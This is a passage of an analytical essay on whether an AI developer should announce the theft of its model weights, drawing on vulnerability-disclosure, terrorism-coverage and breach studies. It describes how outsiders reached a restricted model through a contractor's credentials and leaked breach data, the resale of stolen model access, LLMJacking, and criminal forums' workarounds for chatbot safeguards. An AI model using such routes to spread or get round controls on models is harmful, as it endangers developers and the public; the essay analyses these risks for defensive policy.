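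Announcing a danger while withholding the details can hinder work on defences and make errors harder to correct. In 2013 scientists reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise, but they kept its genetic sequence out of public databases. According to Lewis and colleagues, this severely restricted the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually tested the strains, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins, so the danger was smaller than the original scientists had thought. A developer that gave an alarming description of its own stolen model could also overstate the danger and make its error harder to correct.

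If open-weight models will soon match the stolen one, the premise holds only temporarily. At the current pace, open-weight models catch up with a closed model's hacking ability around four to seven months after its release. The developer in the example discovered the theft some weeks late, so part of that time has already passed, and a criminal would need more time to find a copy. Before long, downloading an equally capable open-weight model would be easier than finding the stolen one.

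That pace may not last. Moonshot is holding back its models' hacking ability, and Baptista reports that in October China proposed export controls that would restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. The hacking estimates also don't cover biology, where a stolen model could keep its lead longer if the companies that publish weights filter out dangerous material. A developer that expects open models to catch up would have to check whether they will do so in the ability that makes its model dangerous.

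## Whether attention leads to attempts and harm

Premise 2 is that an announcement leads more non-state actors to look for the stolen copy or something like it, and that extra harm follows. Zawahiri's message supports the first half, but it is one man's account of his own side's motives. Researchers have measured how publicity affects much larger numbers of attackers, mostly by studying software flaws. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of publicity about a stolen AI model.

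### Attacks on published software flaws

Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish a software flaw before there is a patch to fix it. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) tested the question in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, using 14 decoy computers. The decoys had no real users, so the researchers could treat the traffic to them as hostile.

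The researchers picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. In each period a flaw was secret, published without a patch, or patched. "Secret" meant that no public source had yet described the flaw, though some attackers might already have known about it.

The secret flaws drew slightly more attacks on average than the published ones, but this comparison is misleading because the two groups contained different flaws, and some flaws attract more attackers whether or not they have been published. The researchers therefore looked at how attacks on the same flaw changed over time. They used more than one method, and the results differ between methods.

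| Change in a flaw's status | Extra attacks per computer per day, comparing changes between groups | Extra attacks per computer per day, regression |
|---|---|---|
| Secret to published | +0.74 | +0.11 |
| Published to patched | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| Secret to patched | +0.25 | +0.28 |

With both methods, publishing a secret flaw was found to bring more attacks, but one estimate of the effect is almost seven times the other. The results also differ on whether patching a published flaw reduces attacks. When Arora and colleagues also accounted for the time since publication and patching, they again found that publication increased attacks and that patching a known flaw reduced them. The evidence that publication increases attacks is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase.

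Only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks on the decoys, although the great majority were public throughout. The decoys recorded attempts rather than damage, and they could not record attacks aimed at a particular organisation. A criminal group that wanted a stolen model to use against one bank would not show up in data like these.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, 2015) compares software flaws that were published immediately with flaws that were first reported privately to the software's maker or to security companies. It uses 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms. A seminar summary by Siddharth Bhattacharya dates the alerts to 2006 and 2007.

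Immediate publication made attacks start earlier, spread faster and reach more firms. The attacks also ended sooner, and their total number did not change. Summarizing their study for the LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers gave up earlier because defenders had protected themselves earlier, so they do not conclude that private reporting is better.

They compare early publicity with later publicity, because flaws reported privately usually become public eventually. The comparison therefore can't show what would happen if a developer kept a theft secret permanently. The early end to attacks may not apply to a stolen model either. A company can install a patch for one flaw, but no single patch protects it from a model that finds new ones.

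Mitra and Ransbotham also found that immediate publication had a larger effect when people were reporting many other flaws at the same time, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked security staff. Those staff are now very busy. The security company WithSecure counted a new exploited flaw every two days in the first half of 2025, and models such as Mythos Preview have since added to their workload.

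*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes a study, presented in 2012, of zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before it becomes public. Using data from 11 million computers that ran Symantec's security software, Bilge and Dumitras identified malicious files linked to known flaws and checked when each file had first appeared. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days.

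Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 flaws each affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. The researchers measured this by counting different malicious files, and recorded between 183 and 85,000 more each day. Some were probably the same exploit in new packaging, though the researchers doubted that this could explain the whole increase.

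The study has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of disclosure from growth that was already under way. Attacks that are spreading are easier to notice, and people who notice them may then disclose the flaw. The method also missed some kinds of early attack, including malware that changes its form, and these gaps would make the later rise look steeper. An attack can also spread widely before anyone notices it. According to Bilge and Dumitras, the Conficker worm, which used one of the 18 flaws, went undetected for more than two months and infected about 370,000 computers in that time.

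Like the first users of a zero-day flaw, a thief who keeps stolen weights private has a powerful tool and good reasons to use it quietly. The frightening 100,000-fold rise in attacks happened when everyone else learned about the flaw.

### Why a theft announcement gives away less

Someone who reads that a model has been stolen still has to find the thief, or someone the thief has supplied, to get the weights. Publishing a software flaw, by comparison, gives attackers much of what they need, because the description shows skilled readers where to look and sometimes comes with working exploit code.

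Arora and colleagues set out a simple model that makes the difference clear. In their model, the number of attacks is the product of four things:

- the number of potential attackers
- the share of them who know about the flaw
- the share of those for whom an attack is worth the cost
- the number of attacks each one makes

Publishing a flaw informs more potential attackers about it. It also makes an exploit easier to write or obtain, so an attack becomes worthwhile for more of them. Announcing a model's theft informs more potential attackers that a stolen copy exists but does almost nothing to make a copy easier to get.

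The researchers' data suggest that giving attackers useful information is an important effect of disclosure. The first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, but 16 days after one was published with a patch. The researchers think this is because attackers can study a patch to learn how to exploit the flaw. Both groups of flaws were public, so publicity alone does not explain the difference, though the groups may have differed in other ways.

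The software studies therefore probably overstate the effect a theft announcement would have while the thief keeps the files private. They are much more relevant if somebody posts the weights online, because the announcement would then lead people to something they can download.

### News coverage and terrorist attacks

News coverage of terrorism draws attention without supplying weapons, so it may be a better test of the effect of attention alone. Jetter (2017), in *The effect of media attention on terrorism*, studied 61,132 attack days (days on which a given country suffered at least one terrorist attack) in 201 countries between 1970 and 2012. For each attack day, Jetter counted the *New York Times* articles that mentioned the country, subtracted the country's usual number, and compared the result with the number of attacks there over the following week.

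A correlation between attacks and coverage would prove little, since a country in turmoil may have more of both. Jetter avoided this problem by using one-day natural disasters in the United States. A storm in Tennessee takes up space that the newspaper might have given to a bombing in Iraq, but it has no other obvious effect on terrorists there.

When an attack coincided with such a disaster, the newspaper ran about 0.36 fewer articles mentioning the attacked country, after adjusting for other factors. That country then suffered almost 0.5 fewer attacks over the next week. Dividing the drop in attacks by the drop in articles gives Jetter's main result, that one more article leads to about 1.4 more attacks, with three casualties on average. Jetter found no sign that terrorists were merely postponing attacks until the news was quieter.

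That figure depends heavily on the disaster method. In an ordinary regression that allowed for differences between countries, Jetter found no clear link between coverage and later attacks. The disasters also affected only 2.5 percent of the observations. The effect is surprisingly large for one American newspaper, although its coverage probably reflects what other news organisations were reporting too. On an average attack day, the paper ran about one more article than usual, and about five further attacks followed within a week. If the estimate is right, coverage caused more than a quarter of those attacks.

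Jetter's companion study, *Mediated Terrorism* (2017), found a similar result for al-Qaeda alone. It used deaths in disasters worldwide to estimate the effect of American news about the group. An average amount of coverage led to between 1.2 and 2.3 al-Qaeda attacks in the following week.

These results support the idea that news can change what violent groups do within days. But the groups already had weapons, and the coverage was about attacks in their own countries or by their own members. They may have attacked again because they were getting the publicity they wanted. A theft announcement gives a terrorist group no publicity and could only suggest a new method, as the American warnings did for Zawahiri. Jetter's studies did not test whether news has that effect.

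### Publicity for criminal AI tools

The closest evidence comes from AI tools sold for crime. The best known is WormGPT, a chatbot advertised in 2023 as having no safeguards. Newspapers reported widely on such tools, and security companies used them in their marketing.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked at how users of criminal forums responded. They collected 97,895 threads related to AI from November 2022 to December 2025 and read more than 3,000 of them closely. They later extended the collection to July 2026.

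Many forum users asked for free access to the tools and speculated in long threads about the future of hacking. But WormGPT never appeared in more than about 25 threads at a time. The researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had successfully used such tools to learn to hack or to build working software. Users complained that the code didn't work unless an expert fixed it. Interest fell from early 2024, and most discussion moved to getting around the safeguards on ordinary chatbots.

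The self-described developers of one heavily reported tool blamed the press for exaggerating it. They wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT", and that anyone could get the same results with a well-known trick. The tool ran on GPT-J 6B, a small model that was already free to download. It soon left the market.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of the dark-web forum Dread, found 109 mentions of WormGPT and four similar tools in discussions of fraud. Users discussed AI mostly in connection with the earlier stages of fraud.

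Neither study isolates the effect of publicity. Sellers were advertising on the forums while newspapers were writing about the tools, and ChatGPT had already made many people curious about AI. Hughes and colleagues studied only forums that anyone can join, so they could not see what closed criminal groups were doing. They argue that if the tools had been very useful, guides and related services would have appeared on the open forums anyway.

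The pattern still fits the first half of premise 2 better than the second. Many people heard about the tools and tried to get them, but little harm seems to have resulted. This is partly because the tools were poor, which would not be true of the stolen model in the example.

### The NovelAI and LLaMA leaks

Two earlier leaks made the model files themselves available, and both models spread quickly. Neither was dangerous in the sense used here.

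NovelAI, a company that sells AI writing and image tools, launched an image generator in early October 2022. Within days an intruder broke into its code repositories, and a link to the stolen files appeared on the message board 4chan. The company then confirmed the breach in a statement that mentioned software and source code but not weights, although the leaked files included the model's weights. A popular free program for running image models could soon load them, and hobbyists later blended the model into many others.

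Meta announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on 4chan. As far as anyone has established, someone with access leaked the weights, and there was no break-in. On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released a program that could run the smallest version on a laptop. Meta did not formally announce a theft, though it told reporters that some people had tried to get around its approval process.

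In both cases the files were online before the company commented, so an announcement can't have started the spread. News stories may have led to more downloads later, but no reliable count separates people who came from the news from people who found the link on a forum. The companies' launch publicity probably had more influence, because it had made people want the models only days before the leaks.

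The leaks are therefore good evidence that posted files can spread without an official announcement, but they are little evidence of what an announcement would do while the thief still has the only stolen copy. A direct test would need a case in which the developer announced the theft and the thief had not posted the files, and no such case is publicly known.

### From hearing about a theft to having a copy

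Since there is no such case, the best option is to break the process into steps. Suppose that 1,000 criminal or terrorist groups hear about the theft from the announcement. This number and those below are illustrative, not estimates.

| Step | Thief keeps the files private | Somebody posts the files online |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that hear | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Groups that look for a copy (5%) | 50 | 50 |
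| Groups that find one (2% or 90%) | 1 | 45 |
| Groups that can run it (half) | 0.5 | 22.5 |

On these assumptions, the expected number of new holders is 45 times higher if the files are online. The columns differ only in how easy a copy is to find, which the thief controls. The announcement mainly affects the first two rows.

An expected number of 0.5 new holders can arise in very different situations. If each group has its own small, independent chance of success, there is about a 39 percent chance that at least one of them gets a working copy. But the groups' chances are probably linked, because they all depend on the same thief. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the thief sells openly and all 25 groups that look can buy a copy, and a 98 percent chance that none can. The expected number is still 0.5, but a developer deciding whether to announce the theft should give the 2 percent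 case more weight than it has in that average.

In the second column, the announcement accounts for only some of the 22.5 holders, because many groups would hear about posted files from forums or the news anyway, as people did with LLaMA. If 800 of the 1,000 groups would have heard without the announcement, it accounts for the other 200, and so for 4.5 new holders.

Some people who get a copy would never use it, and others would do only what a free model already allows. If one in five holders caused harm that a free model could not have helped with, the announcement would lead to 0.1 such cases when the thief keeps the files private and 0.9 when the files are online.

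Premise 2 also covers people who go looking for "something like" the stolen model. They can download Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3. If all 50 searching groups settled for a free model and half could run it, the announcement would produce 25 new users of free models, compared with 0.5 for the stolen one. But each could do less harm with a free model, and Moonshot and Z.ai already advertise those models.

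### Hardware and skill

The share of groups that can run the model may be lower than the assumed half. The leaked LLaMA models had between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, and users could compress the smallest to about 4 gigabytes. A leading model today may be hundreds of times larger. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, at about 3 terabytes, would take nearly three days to download over a 100-megabit connection.

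Running the model is harder. A large AI server with eight Nvidia B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of fast memory, so the model would need further compression or two of these servers, which cost several hundred thousand dollars each. Someone could run a compressed copy slowly on cheaper machines, but that would be more useful to an individual who wants a few answers than to a gang that wants to attack thousands of companies. If only 5 percent of the groups that found posted files could run them, there would be about 2 new holders instead of 22.5.

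Hughes and colleagues found that AI helped people who could already program much more than it helped beginners, who mostly did better with ready-made scripts. In 2026 criminals widely used Claude for ordinary programming, but beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results. The data end in July, though, and skill may matter less than it did, because a model that can find a flaw and build the exploit on its own needs less from its user than the chatbots most of these people had tried.

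### Resale and fake offers

A thief can remove both obstacles by selling access instead of copies. The thief keeps the weights and runs the hardware, so the customer needs only an internet connection and some money. Criminals already sell access to AI this way. *Malla* (2024) found services priced at up to $199 a month, with sellers undercutting each other. Hughes and colleagues note that the 212 services in that research relied on only eight systems. One stolen copy could likewise supply hundreds of customers, so counting new holders may badly understate the number of new users.

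An announcement would help a thief sell the stolen model by confirming that it exists and that its developer considers it powerful. It might also give the thief a reason to sell sooner. The owner of a software exploit has a reason to keep quiet, because the exploit's price depends partly on how long the flaw stays undisclosed. A stolen model still works after the theft is announced, but it loses value as free models catch up. With less secrecy left to protect, the thief may prefer to sell while the model is still ahead. This is only a guess about incentives, as there is no record of how a thief has behaved in this position.

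Selling openly is risky for the thief, however. Police and the developer's investigators can pose as customers, and every sale leaves a payment trail. A thief who can find one rich buyer, such as a state, may earn more and attract less notice by selling only to that buyer. In that case, 2 percent overestimates most criminal groups' chance of finding a copy.

The announcement would also attract scammers. Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in scams on criminal forums after January 2026, generally involving fake offers of access to Claude. A famous stolen model would be an even better subject for a scam, because no buyer could complain to the developer. Some sellers would take the money and disappear. Others could pass off an ordinary free model as the stolen one, or offer a download containing malware.

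If there were 49 fake offers for every real one, a group that picked an offer at random would have a 2 percent chance of getting the stolen model. Careful buyers could improve their odds by asking sellers to demonstrate a task that no free model can do, but this would work only until free models matched the stolen one.

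## Whether admitting a theft marks the developer as breachable

Premise 3 is about attackers who want to break in themselves. They may hear of the theft, decide that the developer's defences are weak, and try to steal its other models or its next one. How much the theft should change their view of those defences depends on who did it and what the developer has fixed since.

### How an attacker would revise an estimate

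Bayes' rule is a formula for updating an estimate given new evidence. Evidence should make a claim more believable only if the evidence is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose a criminal group thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it could breach the developer with its own staff, money and tools. It then reads that somebody has stolen the developer's weights, with no details about who did it or how. The group thinks the chance of such an announcement is 60 percent if groups like itself could breach the developer, and 20 percent if they could not, since a stronger attacker might still get in. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

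Now imagine 1,000 developers in this position. Fifty are breachable by the group, and 30 of those announce a theft. The other 950 are not, but 190 of them announce one too. Of the 220 developers with an announced theft, 30 are breachable, which is about 14 percent. As a formula:

(0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.14

The group's estimate of its chances of breaching the developer has nearly tripled, though it still thinks it would probably fail. Naming the thief can greatly change the result.

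| What the group reads | Probability if breachable by the group | Probability if not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody stole the weights | 0.6 | 0.2 | 14% |
| A major state stole the weights | 0.3 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Amateurs stole the weights | 0.1 | 0.01 | 34% |

Only the ratio between the two probabilities affects the answer. A major state can get into companies that a criminal group can't, so a state's success is weak evidence that the group would succeed too. If amateurs stole the model, almost anyone might be able to.

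Whether a higher estimate leads to an attack depends on what an attempt costs and what the weights are worth. Suppose an attempt would cost the group $1 million and would certainly succeed if the developer is breachable, and the weights are worth $10 million to the group. An attempt is then worthwhile if the group thinks the chance that the developer is breachable is above 10 percent. The unattributed theft raises the group's estimate above that threshold, but the theft by a state doesn't. If the developer's alarm also persuaded the group that the weights were worth $25 million, the threshold would fall to 4 percent, and the group would have reason to attack even at its original estimate. An announcement may therefore attract attackers more by convincing them that the weights are valuable than by convincing them that the developer is breachable.

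News of a repair brings the group's estimate of its chance of success back down. If the group thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the repair closed every way in that it could have used, its estimate falls from 14 percent to about 7 percent. If it puts that chance above roughly 63 percent, its estimate ends up lower than before it heard of the theft. When the thief was a major state, the same happens at about 16 percent.

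However, the group has to believe that the developer has fixed the problem. Any developer would like to say so, so the statement is weak evidence unless it would be hard to make falsely. Confirmation from an outside investigator would help. The repair also has to cover more than the thief's route, because the group might have found a different one.

### The unauthorised access to Mythos

The clearest example of this reasoning comes from an incident in which nobody is known to have taken any weights. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a few people in a private online forum got access to the model, which was meant only for selected testers.

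Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made this public on 21 April. Its source, a person familiar with the matter, supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used this person's credentials and worked out the model's location from details exposed in a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. It had used Mythos regularly since gaining access, but reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that nobody would notice. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

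Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

Commentators quickly concluded that more dangerous people could also have got in. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, as saying that if a random forum had got access, "it's already been breached by China". In Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic's Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026), the technology blogger John Gruber asked why anyone should assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies did not have access as well.

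Part of this reasoning is sound, since anything hobbyists can do is probably within reach of a state (the last row of the table). But Lindner inferred that China had got in from the claim that it could have, and neither he nor Gruber offered separate evidence that it had. Lindner also expected leaks because thousands of people probably had access through the 40 or so companies testing the model.

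The incident shows even less about whether anyone could steal the weights, because the forum members only used the model. A developer has to give outside testers access to a model, but it can keep the weight files behind other defences. Readers may miss this difference, and a developer announcing a real theft could expect some of them to draw equally broad conclusions.

The forum members belonged to a group that looks for information about unreleased models, and it did not take news of an earlier break-in at Anthropic to attract them. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing had effectively been a challenge, like a capture-the-flag contest. A launch announcement may tempt such people as much as a theft announcement would.

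### Two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. It discovered the first on 6 October. Intruders had used internal Fireworks credentials to reach some customers' accounts.

Fireworks AI had disclosed its first breach before the second one happened. According to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, the company published its first notice on 9 October. It had then confirmed only that the intruders had reached stored secrets, such as the keys that let programs log in. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that attackers hit an outside cloud provider hosting the company's research machines on 23 October and got into those machines through the provider the next day.

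The order of events fits premise 3, but there are at least three other explanations. The same criminals may have come back. The breaches may also have been two stages of one attack, as 杨 describes them, though Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that Fireworks linked a criminal group to the first and gave no information about who was responsible for the second. Or the second attackers may have been targeting the cloud provider and found Fireworks there.

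The third explanation is that companies like Fireworks were already popular targets. Greig reports that Google's security researchers described a wave of "LLMJacking", in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. Criminals therefore had a reason to attack such companies without a notice from Fireworks.

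For a few accounts, the affected data included "incomplete models", which 杨 describes as unfinished model weights. This comes close to weight theft, but the company did not say that anyone had copied a complete model, and nothing suggests that the unfinished ones were dangerous.

### Whether known victims are attacked again

Researchers can't use single cases to separate the effect of publicity from everything else that makes a company a target. The best test comes from phishing, in which criminals often break into an ordinary website and hide a fake bank page on it. Some lists of these sites are public, while others circulate only among security professionals. If publicity attracted further attackers, the sites on public lists should have been hacked again more often than those on private lists.

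Security researchers Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton compared the two groups in 2009 and found no such difference. In *Evil Searching*, his summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Clayton wrote that publication on PhishTank, a public list, slightly reduced the rate. He and Moore attributed this to owners fixing their sites, which they said had a bigger effect than criminals finding the sites on the list.

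The result is more surprising because criminals clearly do look for sites that others have already broken into. Moore and Clayton had visitor statistics for 2,486 of the sites, including the search terms that led people there. On 204 machines they found searches for software with known flaws, existing phishing pages, or the tools that earlier intruders leave behind. In 25 cases they could watch a site between its first and second break-in. The suspicious search came before the second break-in in four cases, on the same day in 20, and afterwards in one.

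About 10 percent of hacked machines were hacked again within four weeks and about 20 percent within six months. Where there had been suspicious searches, the figures were 20 percent and nearly 50 percent. Clayton cautions that sites that leave their visitor statistics public may be less secure in general.

Attackers did follow signs of weakness, but PhishTank's public list added little to what they could already find with a search engine. A developer's defences are harder to probe from outside, so attackers could learn more from an announcement than they did from PhishTank. A developer with thousands of machines also cannot fix the problem in an afternoon, as a website's owner often can.

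Two studies of companies with repeated breaches are less useful here because neither compares breaches that became public with breaches that stayed secret. UCCS's *How data breaches inform company methods and policies* describes a study of 1,014 breaches at American companies between 2021 and 2024. Large firms and firms that spent more on research, equipment and advertising were more likely to have repeat incidents, which the university attributes partly to their visibility. A leading AI developer has most of these traits before it announces anything. *Understanding the antecedents of repeat data breach incidents for firms* (Nwankpa and Schooley, 2025) proposes that leadership changes, exposure through suppliers and the signals outsiders perceive all affect whether a firm is breached again. Its idea about signals is close to premise 3.

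CPO Magazine's *67% Of Businesses Suffer Repeat Cyber Attacks Within 12 Months* reports that two-thirds of attacked companies in a survey by Cymulate, which sells security products, were attacked again within a year. The figure would be high even if nobody heard about the first attack, because a company with weak defences usually still has them a few months later.

Criminals can also learn privately who is breachable. Matthijs van der Wel-ter Weel of Orange Cyberdefense told Techzine that hackers who work with several criminal groups can sell or share their access to a victim, and that other groups then attack it, often with great success. A thief who has been inside an AI developer could do the same, even if the developer kept the theft secret. The buyer would get a working route in, which is far more useful than the news that one exists.

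### The SEC's disclosure rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to decide whether admitting a breach invites more breaches when it adopted a rule on serious cyberattacks in 2023. The rule requires publicly traded companies to disclose an attack publicly within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor.

SEC commissioner Hester Peirce voted against the disclosure rule. In *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers* (Peirce, 2023), she warned that disclosures would signal to other would-be attackers "an opportune time to attack". She cited a letter from the security company Rapid7, which said that news of an incident may lead copycats to probe the affected company and find the same weakness before anyone has fixed it. The SEC accepted some risk of tipping off attackers, but said that investors' need for timely information justified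 it and that some companies were already taking that risk by disclosing voluntarily.

The rule allows a company to delay disclosure if the US Attorney General finds that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The company can wait 30 days, then another 30, and in extraordinary circumstances 60 more. After these 120 days, it needs a special order from the SEC. Peirce doubted that a company could get the Attorney General's approval within four days. The theft of a dangerous model seems more likely to qualify than most incidents, and the delay could give the developer time for repairs. But the rule covers only companies subject to the SEC's rules, and only thefts they judge to be material.

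Banks have since tried to get rid of the rule. In SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking on the Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident* (2025), five trade groups argued that it may expose companies to further attacks and that criminals had used it for extortion. In one case, a ransomware gang reported its own victim to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack. In April 2026, according to ICBA (2026), the groups also said that published operational details can serve as a "roadmap for threat actors".

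Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank that supported mandatory reporting, calls the roadmap claim "a stretch". He points out in American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* that companies don't have to say which flaw the attackers used or how they got in. Anjelica Dortch, who works for one of the banking groups, replies that even a filing without details can act as a signal. An attacker's AI system could watch the SEC's database for new filings and scan each company that files one.

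Dortch's version is the one that matters for premise 3, because a developer can leave the details out of an announcement but can't leave out the theft. It has also become more plausible. The two official and industry assessments of AI hacking that American Banker cites against it date from 2024 and January 2025, before any model could build an exploit from start to finish. Still, scanning takes so little effort that an attacker with such a model might as well scan every bank, including those that haven't filed anything.

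Neither side has shown whether companies that disclosed were attacked more often afterwards. There are also few disclosures to study. In the two years after the SEC clarified its disclosure rule in 2024, only 29 companies reported a material incident under it, while 50 disclosed incidents voluntarily. The evidence on extortion is firmer, but it concerns attackers who are already inside a company's systems and want money to keep quiet, whereas the thief in the example has demanded nothing.

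### When secrecy pays in security games

Game theorists have studied a similar choice in defence against terrorism. In their models a defender decides what to reveal about its security, and an attacker decides whether and where to strike. Zhuang and Bier (2011), in *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation*, allow the defender to tell the truth, lie or say nothing.

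The result depends on what the attacker already knows. If the attacker knows everything relevant about the defender except its latest decision, honesty is at least as good as secrecy, because a defender that has invested in strong security wants the attacker to know. If the defender has private information, such as how well its defences work, secrecy or deception can be strictly better, because a weak defender can gain by looking like a strong one.

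*Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) extends this to repeated attacks. The attacker starts with a probability for each of two types of defender. It learns for certain which type it faces if the two types send different signals, and learns nothing from the signal if they send the same one.

The attacker also learns from the results of attacks. In the model, the chance of success is the attacker's effort divided by the sum of that effort and the strength of the defence. With an effort of 1, an attack succeeds half the time against a defence of 1 and one time in five against a defence of 4. An attacker who thought there was a 5 percent chance that the developer had the weaker defence would raise that to about 12 percent after seeing an attack succeed. This is the same calculation as the criminal group's, except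 that the probabilities come from the strength of the defences.

The game seems to support a developer keeping a theft secret, since the developer's defences are private information and have just failed. But the game has only one attacker, who always sees how each attack turned out. After a real theft, the thief knows the result and other attackers don't, so secrecy is more valuable than in the game. The game's defender also chooses what to disclose about its security spending, such as police patrols, and has no stolen property that others might need to know about.

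In these games, Zhuang and colleagues also find that a defender can't gain from secrecy or deception for more than one period if the attacker can see the previous period's defences, because the attacker compares the signal with the actual defences. These results come from numerical examples, as the general model was too complex to solve, and in other examples the defences stay hidden for longer. *Reasons for Secrecy and Deception in Homeland‐Security Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2010) reviews the wider research on why a defender might choose secrecy or deception.

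Suppose that all 1,000 developers in the earlier calculation always announced their thefts. The 220 that had announced one would look riskier than before, at 14 percent, while the 780 that had not would look safer, at about 2.6 percent. The average would still be 5 percent. Always announcing thefts would therefore shift attackers' attention from the developers that had not announced one to those that had. A developer whose weights had just been stolen might prefer silence for this reason, even if the industry as a whole would be no worse off. Attackers might still do more harm overall if they concentrated on the developers that really were weak.

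### Repairs and warnings to rivals

Those developers would also have the strongest reason to improve. The main reply to premise 3 is that exposure forces a company to fix its defences, so attackers who respond to the news arrive too late. The phishing study supports this reply, and so does an experiment by Vasek and Moore in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* They took websites reported for spreading malware and notified the people responsible for some of them. Within a day, 32 percent of the sites with a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13 percent of those without one.

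But those notices were private, and many of the recipients presumably hadn't known they had a problem. The developer in the example already knows, so publicity could add only pressure from customers, investors and officials. That pressure matters most if the developer would otherwise put off expensive work.

Private pressure can be enough to make a company act. Notion, a customer of Fireworks, disconnected its systems and deleted its data there after Fireworks contacted it on 2 November, a week before the updated public notice. OpenAI also fixed its defences after a private report. In July 2026 researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used Claude to help them break into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account, and then reached the company's private code. They told OpenAI before the break-in became public, and it paid them $6,500. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's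 Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reported the break-in that September, along with OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the flaws and cancelled the affected logins, so readers hoping to copy the attack also learned that this route was closed.

Someone who steals model weights is unlikely to explain how they got in, and the developer may not know. If the developer announces the theft before it finds out, other attackers have a reason to hurry. Premise 3 is strongest in this situation, particularly if the thief seems to have had limited resources.

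Rival developers could benefit from hearing about the theft, because they use many of the same suppliers. The Mythos incident depended partly on information lost in a breach at another company, and the second Fireworks breach came through a cloud provider. A rival that learns which supplier the thief used can check its own connections, change its credentials and look for the same intruder. But it needs technical details that the developer would leave out of a public notice, so a confidential warning would help it more.

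## What the public and small defenders gain from a warning

Premise 4 compares the harms of an announcement with its benefits. The benefit is the harm that people avoid because the announcement led someone to act who would otherwise have acted later or not at all. A clinic that reads the news and installs its updates a month early adds to the benefit, but a bank that had already heard privately and a worried reader who can do nothing useful do not.

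Suppose, for illustration, that 6,000 clinics hear about the theft and 300 of them improve their security as a result. Without the improvements, each of the 300 would have a 1 percent chance of being attacked with the stolen model over the next year. The improvements halve that chance, so the announcement prevents 1.5 attacks on average. If an attack costs a clinic $500,000 and the improvements cost each clinic $2,000, the 300 clinics together spend $600,000 to save $750,000. The benefit can therefore be small even when hundreds of organisations respond.

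The same improvements also keep out ordinary criminals. If each clinic had a separate 4 percent chance of an ordinary attack, the improvements would prevent six such attacks and save $3 million. Most of the benefit in this example therefore comes from stopping ordinary attacks. A general warning about AI hacking that didn't mention a theft might achieve much of that benefit, and governments gave several such warnings in 2026.

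### What defenders can do

In May the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to prepare for a rush of software updates as AI uncovers more flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"* reports that the agency advised them to start with internet-facing equipment. Computer Weekly reports that the advice was for all organisations, "irrespective of size". In June, New Zealand's NCSC, in *Frontier AI* (2026), recommended connecting fewer systems to the internet, applying updates quickly and assuming that an intruder will eventually get in. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports that Australia's signals intelligence agency said it was no longer safe to assume that attackers are many months behind the best models.

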